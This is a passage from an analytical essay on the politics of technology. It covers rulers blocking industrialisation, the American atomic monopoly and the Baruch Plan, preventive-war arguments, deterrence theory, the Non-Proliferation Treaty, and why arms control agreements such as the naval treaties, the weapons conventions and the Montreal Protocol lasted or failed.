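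Ding tests the argument on three periods. Britain pulled ahead between 1780 and 1840 because it had many mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery, while France had the inventions but too few people to maintain them. Germany dominated the chemical industry before the First World War, but the United States overtook Britain in productivity, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. The third case is Japan's challenge to the United States between 1960 and 2000. Ding's doctoral thesis, which has the same title, describes how Japan led in producing important electronic components, while American businesses adopted computers faster and American universities trained more computer scientists. Japan stopped catching up in the 1990s.

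Three cases cannot rule out other causes. The United States had a much larger home market than Britain, and Japan's stagnation followed a crash in share and land prices. A general-purpose technology is also easier to recognise in hindsight than when a government has to decide what to support. Ding's theory explains economic leadership, but military power can change much faster. In 1842 a few steamers were enough to threaten Beijing's grain supply, and starting to train engineers that spring would have been too late to help China.

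### Why a ruler might refuse a machine

Some rulers blocked new machines even though a richer country would have given them more to tax. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains that industry can enrich a ruler's rivals or bring discontented workers together in cities. Either can threaten the ruler's hold on power, and a ruler who falls from power also loses the tax revenue.

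Suppose a ruler takes 40 of an output of 100, and a machine would raise his take to 60. If he is secure either way, he adopts it. If it would reduce his chance of keeping power from 1 to 0.5, he can expect only 30, so he blocks it. But a ruler whose chance is 0.5 either way can expect 30 with the machine and 20 without it, so he adopts it too. The choice depends on how much the machine adds to the danger, and with these numbers a ruler blocks it if it would reduce his chance of keeping power by more than a third.

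In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, refusing a technology is also politically risky for a ruler, because his subjects know that a new ruler would adopt it. The technology multiplies output by α, and µ is the ruler's advantage over his rivals. γ, which is at least 1, measures how much of that advantage depends on nothing changing. The ruler keeps power with probability 0.5 + µ if he adopts, and 0.5 + γµ − (α − 1) if he refuses, with both capped at 1. The table shows an improvement that raises output by a tenth and the ruler's take from 40 to 44 (α = 1.1, γ = 2).

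| Ruler's advantage (µ) | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Expected take | Chance if he refuses | Expected take | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 22 | 0.4 | 16 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 30.8 | 0.8 | 32 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 1 | 44 | 1 | 40 | Adopts |

A ruler gains from blocking new machines only when he has a moderate advantage over his rivals. With no advantage, he cannot risk disappointing his subjects, and with a large one, he has nothing to fear from letting the machines in. Acemoglu and Robinson place nineteenth-century American politicians in the group with no advantage and the British aristocracy in the group with a large one.

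Income from the old order makes blocking more attractive. If the ruler in the first example also receives 30 from the labour of serfs, staying in power is worth 70 without the machine and 90 with it. He will then refuse the machine if it reduces his chance of survival by more than 22%, rather than by more than a third. A foreign threat makes blocking less attractive. Suppose the ruler has no income from serfs and would be secure without the machine, except for a 60% chance of losing his throne to an invader, which the machine would remove. Refusing is then worth only 16 to him, while adopting is still worth 30.

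Blocking is wasteful, and in principle the people who would gain from the machine could pay the ruler to accept it. Suppose the machine would raise output from 100 to 150 and his subjects' share from 60 to 90, but give him only an even chance of keeping power. His subjects could promise him a pension of 20 if he fell. He would then expect 30 from his share of output and 10 from the pension, which together match the 40 he has now. A slightly larger pension would leave both sides better off.

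But he could not make them pay once he had fallen, and his successors would prefer to keep the money. This commitment problem is hard to solve because he would lose the power he needs to enforce the bargain. If he kept enough soldiers to collect the pension, he would not really have given up power. Payment in advance does not work well either, because the future factory owners are not rich yet, and the ruler could take their money and still refuse the machine.

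### Railways and factories in Europe and Asia

Acemoglu and Robinson apply the theory to nineteenth-century Europe and Japan, using the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person. The estimates are scaled so that Britain's level in 1900 equals 100.

| | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
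| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Japan | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| China | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Russia and Austria-Hungary are prominent examples of countries whose rulers blocked new machines. Both had absolute monarchs and landowners who lived partly off the forced labour of peasants. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that Austria's rulers came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". The Austrian emperor Francis I, who died in 1835, is said to have refused a railway for that reason. In Russia the finance minister, Egor Kankrin, thought railways would encourage pointless travel and make people restless. In 1849 the Russian government restricted new factories in Moscow, where it feared a concentration of workers.

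Neither government blocked industry completely. Austria let the Rothschild bank build a steam railway from Vienna in the 1830s, and Tsar Nicholas I overruled his ministers to build a line between St Petersburg and Moscow, which opened in 1851. Still, when Britain and France attacked Crimea in 1854, Russia had no railway south of Moscow and had to supply its army by cart. After losing the war, it freed the serfs and encouraged railways and then heavy industry. The old fears proved reasonable in October 1905, when striking railway workers stopped much of the network and Nicholas II had to promise an elected parliament.

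Prussia's rulers were also suspicious of railways at first, and one line caused the kind of trouble they feared. In 1847 King Frederick William IV needed a loan for a railway to East Prussia and had to ask an assembly to approve it. The assembly refused unless he let it meet regularly. After the revolutions of 1848, however, the monarchy and the landed nobles, known as Junkers, gradually allied with industrialists who also feared the workers. The new constitution gave the monarchy and nobles a large share of power, so they could let industry grow without expecting to lose everything. German industrial output per person rose more than fivefold between 1860 and 1913.

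Acemoglu and Robinson's theory explains this change in Prussia well, but it is hard to say in advance which rulers were secure. Nicholas I faced no revolution at home in 1848, while the Prussian king had to withdraw his troops from Berlin. This suggests that Nicholas was more secure and so, according to the theory, should have been more willing to accept factories. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that their readings of these cases are speculative, and they call for statistical tests. Reason's *Why Economic Backwardness Persists* describes their history as "somewhat potted", but also reports that a later study of data from many countries supports the theory.

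The figures also fit this argument only partly. Between 1860 and 1913, industrial output per person grew about as fast in Austria-Hungary as in Japan, and in 1913 it was still much higher in Austria-Hungary. If Austria-Hungary's rulers held industry back, they did so mostly before 1860. Other causes, such as poor transport across mountains, may have mattered as much as the rulers' fear of revolution.

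Japan is the best example of a foreign threat leading rulers to adopt new technology. Its leaders had seen Britain defeat China, and the American warships showed that Japan could be next. The men who replaced the shoguns in 1868 had less to lose from change, and in the model a new ruler always adopts new technology. They opened a railway from Tokyo to Yokohama in 1872. They also abolished the lords' domains and the samurai's stipends within a few years, although many of the new rulers were samurai themselves.

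China faced the same threat earlier and suffered more from it. Its government built modern arsenals and shipyards in the 1860s but was much more wary of railways. In 1876 foreign merchants opened a short line near Shanghai without permission. Chinese officials bought it the next year and tore up the track.

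## The atomic bomb, from American monopoly to a bargain among few states

The Soviet Union reacted to the atomic bomb much as Japan had reacted to American warships, by trying to acquire the same technology quickly. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities in August, and Stalin launched a crash programme the same month. The American monopoly lasted four years. How people wanted to use the monopoly depended partly on how long they expected it to last.

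### How long would the monopoly last?

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project that built the bomb, gave three estimates in three months of 1945 of how long another country would need to build one. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, he told the War Department that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. He then told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to twenty years, and the Senate that the Soviets would probably need closer to twenty if they worked in complete secrecy. President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" manage it, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years.

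The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as they became more precise. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), the agency's first estimate, in October 1946, was that the Soviets would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, its analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

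Groves knew, as most physicists did not, that the United States and its allies had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. But uranium was fairly common once people looked for it, and the Soviets learned to use poor ore. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much was extracting uranium metal from ore. Analysts calculated that the calcium was enough to produce 60 tons of uranium a month, then set the figure aside because it did not fit their estimate of Soviet ore reserves.

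Gordin argues that Groves was right about the obstacles but underestimated Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. Spies inside the Manhattan Project also helped the Soviet effort, and none of the American forecasts explicitly allowed for them.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, endorsed a plan for an international authority that would own the materials and plants needed to make bombs. Only the authority could lawfully run such plants, so any plant run by a country would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

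Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would wait until the controls were working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then discuss enforcement, and that the veto stay.

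Each plan's order of steps would have left one side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its industry to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs, and if the agreement then collapsed, the Americans would have known what to target. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs with no means of checking Soviet laboratories. Under either plan, American engineers would still have known how to build another bomb.

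Baruch's manner did not help. Time's *The Inflexibles* criticized him for giving Gromyko three days to agree, and argued that a country immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too. At the end of December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the vote from having any effect.

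Soviet documents suggest that a more tactful negotiator would also have failed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from late 1946 in which Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for not mentioning international control. Stalin let him add a proposal for inspection bodies, but the bomb programme continued. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

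These two remarks describe different games. If Stalin would have built the bomb whatever the Americans did, his preferences were those of a prisoner's dilemma, and no reassurance could have changed his mind. If he built it because he expected Truman to keep his, the game could have been a stag hunt. The Soviets started in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, but the Americans already had the bomb by then, so the date is consistent with both games. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for control made between 1944 and 1946. The physicist Niels Bohr made the earliest, urging Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready. They refused, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded.

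### Von Neumann, Russell and preventive war

Some people thought the United States should use its advantage before losing it. The best-known remark is John von Neumann's: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He is supposed to have added that if the bombing was set for five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock.

The source for von Neumann's remark is Blair's *Passing of a Great Mind* (1957), an obituary in Life magazine that dates the remark to 1950 but does not say whom he was speaking to. Because it is an obituary, he could not confirm or deny the quotation. An essay on Bunk, a website that republishes writing on American history, suggests that he may have said it for effect, since he enjoyed provoking people. But Blair also reports that von Neumann had wanted to use atomic weapons against the Soviet Union before it had its own, and was one of the few scientists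 to support preventive war. The obituary is therefore reasonable evidence of his general view but weaker evidence of his exact words. If the date is right, he was still arguing for war after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell left a much fuller record. In September 1945 he wrote to a friend that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. The next month he argued in print that the West should form an alliance and press Russia to join. If Russia refused after time to reflect, war would be justified and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". In May 1948 he wrote to an American correspondent that war would be worthwhile even if it ruined Western Europe, and that he did not think the Russians would yield without a war.

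Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell was proposing a conditional threat of war, meant to make the Soviets accept international control of atomic energy. Russell's published words mostly support this. In another article of 1948, he ranked a peaceful division of the world above even an American victory. Von Neumann's reported remark, by contrast, included no condition that Moscow could have met to avoid being bombed.

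Even so, the distinction is a weaker defence of Russell than Blitz suggests. A man who threatens war while expecting the other side to refuse his demands must expect to fight. Russell acknowledged this in a BBC interview, which The Spectator (1996) dates to 1959. Asked whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He added that he had not advocated a nuclear war, but that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have their bluff called. Six years earlier he had dismissed the same story as a Communist invention.

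The American government rejected preventive war. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, called it "generally unacceptable to Americans" and warned that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". It also doubted that military victory would settle the conflict with communism. That September the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Major General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic sites in a week.

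### Why a declining power might attack

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when war is costly and they could agree on its likely result without fighting. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that this problem underlies several causes of war that seem different, and that it is most dangerous when power shifts far and fast.

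Suppose A and B dispute a stream of benefits worth 1 a year. A would win a war with probability 0.9 now, but only 0.5 from next year, when B will have a new weapon. War settles the dispute permanently and costs each side 0.1 a year forever. The discount factor is 0.9, so this year counts for a tenth of the discounted average and all later years together for nine-tenths.

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it keeps the peace, B can at most give it everything this year, which adds 0.1 to A's average. From next year B could get 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 by fighting, so it will leave A no more than 0.6. Peace is therefore worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 to A, which is less than 0.8, so A attacks.

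Both sides lose by this. B can expect nothing from a war, because its losses from fighting would cancel out its one-in-ten chance of winning. If B could promise A 0.9 permanently, A would get more than the 0.8 it expects from war, and B would keep 0.1. But B will want to renegotiate once it has the weapon.

A higher cost of war makes peace possible.

| Yearly cost of war to each side | A's average from war now | A's best average from peace | Result |
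|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | A attacks |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.82 | Peace is possible |

With these probabilities, the change happens when the cost is about 0.18. A smaller shift in power can also keep the peace. If B's weapon cut A's chance of winning only to 0.7, then even at the lower cost, peace could give A up to 0.82, slightly more than war would.

In a war against the Soviet Union, the United States probably faced heavy losses and a chance of success below 0.9. The Americans had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe while the bombs fell. By 1950 the Soviets could also retaliate. Time's *Background For War* judged that they could do terrible damage to the United States and take Western Europe, which would be worth more to them than everything the Americans could destroy. The mistaken forecasts may also have helped keep the peace,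 because a government that expected its monopoly to last until 1953 did not have to decide on war in 1949.

The theory is hard to test on this case because it counts moral revulsion of the kind in NSC-68 as a drawback of attacking, and a large enough drawback can explain any peace. It is better at predicting who gets attacked. Israel bombed unfinished reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when neither country had a bomb or could do Israel much harm in return.

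### Enemies with something in common

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly. American planners expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 bombs in 1953 and 200 by 1954 or 1955, according to an estimate released by the National Security Archive. Once both sides could destroy cities, they shared at least an interest in avoiding war.

A few months after the test, Flood and Dresher ran a prisoner's dilemma experiment at RAND to check whether people play the equilibrium, in which both players defect. Instead, both cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds. Others soon saw the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each superpower was safer with more bombs, whatever the other did, but the two would have been better off if they both had fewer.

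The economist Thomas Schelling took the argument furthest in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He treated pure conflict as a special case and most conflicts, including the Cold War, as bargaining in which each side's success depends on what the other does. Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, is a bargain of this kind. The threat works only if the other side also believes that not attacking will keep it safe.

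Schelling was especially worried about wars that neither side wanted. The stag hunt described earlier can represent this danger if "share" means waiting and "race" means striking first. A state that puts the chance of being attacked above one in three does better to strike, although both sides prefer peace, and each may fear the other mainly because the other is afraid. If both have missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike, starting a war might be worth only 10 whatever the enemy does. Waiting is still worth 60 if the enemy waits and 20 if it attacks, so waiting is better however deep the distrust. A country can therefore be safer when its enemy is able to retaliate, and a weapon that threatens the enemy's missiles can make the country that has it less safe.

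Schelling also explained how a government could make a threat that it would be mad to carry out. Suppose the harm to the United States would be 5 from losing West Berlin and 100 from a nuclear war. Nobody would believe a threat to start the war deliberately. But a military step with a 2% risk of escalating to nuclear war has an expected harm of only 2, so the United States might well take it, and the Soviet Union would run the same risk. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

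Russell had turned against nuclear threats by the time he wrote *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), in which he compared them to chicken, a game played by reckless young men in cars. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 resembled the game while it lasted. The Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, the United States blockaded the island, and each waited for the other to give way. But the crisis ended in a trade, whereas in the version of chicken shown in the table, one driver swerves and gets nothing for it. Nikita Khrushchev removed the missiles, and John Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.

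Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), asked when states that want only safety end up in an arms race anyway. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they arm in turn. Jervis argued that the danger is greatest where attack is easier than defence and the same weapons serve both purposes, and least where defence is easier and a state can arm in ways that clearly threaten nobody. Submarine-launched missiles aimed at cities come close to the safer case, because they deter an attack but cannot disarm the enemy.

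These ideas explain well why the superpowers never fought each other directly, why they set up a hotline in 1963, and why they later agreed to limit their own arsenals. They do not explain why those arsenals were so large. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, far more than retaliation required, while China, which was on bad terms with both superpowers for years, kept only a few hundred. Rivalry between armed services and plans to destroy the enemy's weapons before launch both account for some of the excess.

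Deterrence has also not prevented smaller wars. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs. Luck may also be part of the reason there has been no nuclear war since 1945, but we cannot tell how large a part from a single history.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The superpowers also shared an interest in keeping everyone else from getting the bomb. In 1967, in the middle of the Vietnam War, they submitted identical drafts of a treaty to prevent its spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear materials.

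In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament and to help the others use nuclear energy peacefully. About thirty countries now generate electricity from nuclear energy. The treaty thus allowed fairly broad access to reactors while limiting the power that comes with the bomb to a few states. The five gained the most because they kept their weapons, while their promise to pursue disarmament had no deadline or penalty.

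Countries without the bomb still had a reason to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they feared their neighbours getting the bomb more than they envied the five nuclear powers that could keep it. Two neighbours are in a stag hunt if both would rather do without the bomb but each would want one if the other had it. Inspections give each of them grounds to trust the other. The United States had also promised to protect many of the countries best able to build a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, and they might have lost that protection by building one.

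Nine states have the bomb today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many people expected far more nuclear states. Kennedy said in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz had considered what Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland would need to build a bomb, and only Russia, France and China did. Some of the credit for the low number belongs to alliances and American pressure rather than the treaty, since the governments most willing to sign had often already decided against a bomb.

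South Africa is the only country to have built its own bombs and given them all up. It dismantled six around 1990, when its white government was preparing to give up power and the Soviet threat was fading. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by 1996. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so the weapons Ukraine gave up were not a working deterrent. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya abandoned its bomb programme in 2003, and eight years later Western aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. These cases give other governments reason to doubt promises made to states that give up their weapons or programmes.

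The treaty is in poor condition. It has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), but in May 2026 the third review conference in a row ended without agreement. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called this "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a paragraph declaring that Iran had broken its obligations and could never have nuclear weapons. When Viet tried to save at least a procedural text, Russia, China and Iran blocked it.

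The United States and Israel attacked Iran, a member of the treaty, in 2026. On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for a review of whether to leave the treaty. The assembly said repeated threats against Iran's nuclear capabilities showed that the country could no longer rely on international institutions and needed a deterrent, Diao and Shadati (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. By 23 November bills to withdraw were before parliament, and Ebrahim Azizi, a member, said deputies were willing to pass them, according to Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine Profile.

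A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice, so the law is a weak barrier. The greater danger is that neighbours in a stag hunt, who each forgo the bomb as long as they expect the others to, will stop trusting one another. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow if Iran built a bomb, and each further country that built one would give others a reason to doubt the restraint of the rest.

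Attacks can also be counterproductive. Bombing a laboratory may only delay the weapon and convince the targeted state that it needs one, whereas war in the model settles the dispute for good.

### Orwell's forecast

In October 1945 George Orwell, relying only on newspapers, accepted the common view that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years, which proved a better forecast than the CIA's. He reasoned that if the bomb was as hard to make as a battleship, only two or three huge states would have it. They would tacitly agree never to use it on each other and would live in a permanent "cold war", a phrase he helped to popularise. Large wars would end, but subject peoples and oppressed classes would lose all hope of revolt.

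He was largely right about relations between the great powers. The bomb stayed rare, the two superpowers never used it on each other, and their hostility lasted more than forty years. Nine states now have the bomb, more than he expected, but Russia and the United States still own most of the warheads.

His forecast for everyone else was wrong. Dozens of colonies won independence from Britain and France while both had the bomb. Nuclear powers lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan to opponents without nuclear weapons. They did not use the bomb because doing so would have harmed them more than defeat. In 1989 crowds brought down communist governments across Eastern Europe, and in 1991 the Soviet Union broke up even though it had tens of thousands of warheads. A ruler cannot use a hydrogen bomb on a demonstration in his own capital. Moscow used tanks to crush the revolts in Hungary in 1956 and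 Czechoslovakia in 1968.

The bomb is therefore evidence against Orwell's rule as a claim about despotism within states, since it is among the most expensive weapons ever made and its owners have included stable democracies as well as North Korea. The rule describes relations between states better, because nine governments can threaten a kind of destruction that the others cannot threaten in return.

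## Agreements to limit weapons and harmful technologies: which lasted

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed several times to limit the nuclear weapons that made them superpowers. Other agreements have covered battleships, biological and chemical weapons, and the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Some lasted for decades and others collapsed, but in all of them a member might cheat in secret.

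### How slow detection changes the threshold

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma between states A and B, each state noticed at once if the other raced, and sharing needed a discount factor of at least 0.5. Suppose instead that the victim notices only after *k* periods. The cheat then gets 80 in each of those periods and 40 in every later one. Sharing, which is worth 60 throughout, is at least as good if

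60 ≥ 80(1 − δᵏ) + 40δᵏ, that is, if δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

The discount factor must therefore be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period, 0.71 if it takes two and 0.87 if it takes five. States that mind each other's gains must be more patient. At a relative weight of 0.5, the minimum is 0.8 if detection takes one period and 0.96 if it takes five.

Detection may also depend on luck. If the victim has a fixed chance *d* of noticing in each period, the discount factor must be at least 1/(1 + *d*), which is 0.83 for a one-in-five chance.

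How quickly a weapon can be built also matters. A country that starts building an illegal battleship gains little if its rivals hear of it two years before the ship can sail, but a biological weapon might be ready before anyone suspects it exists.

### Why states refuse inspections

Inspectors could shorten the delay, and they cost far less than an arms race, yet states rarely let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles also learns what else is there and how to attack it.

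In their model, one state could arm secretly, and the other could respond with war or an arms race. A deal is possible only if the inspecting state has a good enough chance of catching cheating but doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the inspected state could allow more inspections.

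Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, so B will cheat unless A has at least a 25% chance of catching it in each period. The deal is worth 60 a period to A. Attacking would be worth 35 without inspections, but inspections show A what to aim at. If every 10 percentage points of detection add 8 to the value of attacking, a 25% chance of detection raises that value to 55, and A keeps the deal. If every 10 points add 12, the value rises to 65, and A attacks. No deal works in this second case, because inspections loose enough to keep A from attacking would not stop B from cheating.

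Coe and Vaynman look for this trade-off in three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit battleships, which they could observe from outside. They could not tell military from civilian aircraft production without inspections, and they never agreed to limit air forces. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany complied. Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned this, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to protect it.

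During the Cold War, talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites became able to count missile silos from space. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. Its negotiators later proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would identify banned missiles as they left but would not reveal the technical details of other missiles.

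Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the security office that protected him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his domestic opponents. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

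The war might well have happened even without the trade-off, though Coe and Vaynman conclude that it would not have. Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and an American government that wanted him gone might have rejected any deal that left him in power. States can also exaggerate the danger of inspections. In the 1980s Soviet leaders decided that their generals objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

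The arms races in the study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off arose in these races, but nobody knows how much of that spending it caused.

### Five agreements

| Agreement | What members gained | How they could detect cheating | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Cheaper navies | Spies and newspapers | Japan withdrew |
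| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Fewer states with biological weapons | No inspections | Survives, despite a large Soviet violation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Destruction of rivals' stocks | Inspections | Survives, despite Syrian attacks |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Protection from ultraviolet light | Air sampling | Trade bans and payments preserve it |
| American–Soviet and American–Russian nuclear limits (1972–2026) | A more predictable rival | Satellites, later also inspections | The last treaty expired |

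### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty set the battleship fleets of Britain and the United States at equal tonnage and Japan's at three-fifths of that, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It spared all five a building race they could hardly afford. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because Britain and the United States promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan's smaller fleet dominant near home.

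Cheating was hard to hide because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. According to Coe and Vaynman, the British Admiralty knew that spies might miss a small excess in a ship's tonnage but thought they would easily detect a large one. Rivalry moved to cruisers, whose numbers were not limited until a second agreement, made in London in 1930.

Japan left the treaty openly, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. Many of its naval officers resented the three-fifths ratio, and after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, its leaders increasingly saw the United States as an obstacle to their plans for China. Better monitoring would not have saved the treaty, because the Japanese government no longer wanted what it offered. The limits ended on the last day of 1936, and Britain began building two new battleships the next day.

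### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union had long opposed inspections on its territory. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, so it had little to lose by signing.

The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. If each period is one year, a 14-year delay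 in detection raises the discount factor needed for cooperation to 0.95.

The threat of punishment was also weak. The United States did not restart its own programme after Pasechnik defected, because it had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones. In 2001 it rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would expose defensive research and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. Biological weapons, which can start from one small vial, present the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting cheating and protecting secrets.

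Poison gas is easier to inspect because an army needs tonnes of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention created an organisation in The Hague to check declared stocks and visit chemical factories. The inspection rules let the host country cover up unrelated secrets. Members also restrict trade in the most dangerous chemicals with non-members. By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile, members had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes they had declared.

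Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none has.

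### Why the Montreal Protocol enforces itself

The Montreal Protocol phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so each is tempted to leave the phase-out to others.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, doubts that repeated interaction alone can solve such problems. After one country cheats, all would do better to renegotiate than to stop cooperating for good, so a country that cheats can expect forgiveness. This may make full cooperation among three or more countries impossible to sustain. Cooperation is also often hardest where it would achieve most, because deterring cheating then requires harsh punishments, which usually hurt the countries that impose them.

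The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading with non-members in the banned gases or in products that contain them. Members would want to carry out this threat, because otherwise CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty, and members would lose business without saving the ozone layer. Rich members also pay poor ones the extra cost of switching to substitutes.

Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 6, and the trade ban costs an outsider 1 for every 10% of world trade that members account for. The country joins once members account for more than 60% of world trade. If members also pay 4 of that 6, it joins once they account for more than 20%. The trade ban has turned joining into a stag hunt, in which a country is better off joining only if enough others do.

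India behaved much as this example suggests. It planned to expand CFC production and at first refused to join. It signed in 1992 because its export market was shrinking and members had promised to help pay for the change, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, and Barrett judges that this hint worked. He adds in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) that members had never needed to impose the ban on non-members.

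Barrett acknowledges that conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harms every country, replacing the gases that cause it was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the substitutes.

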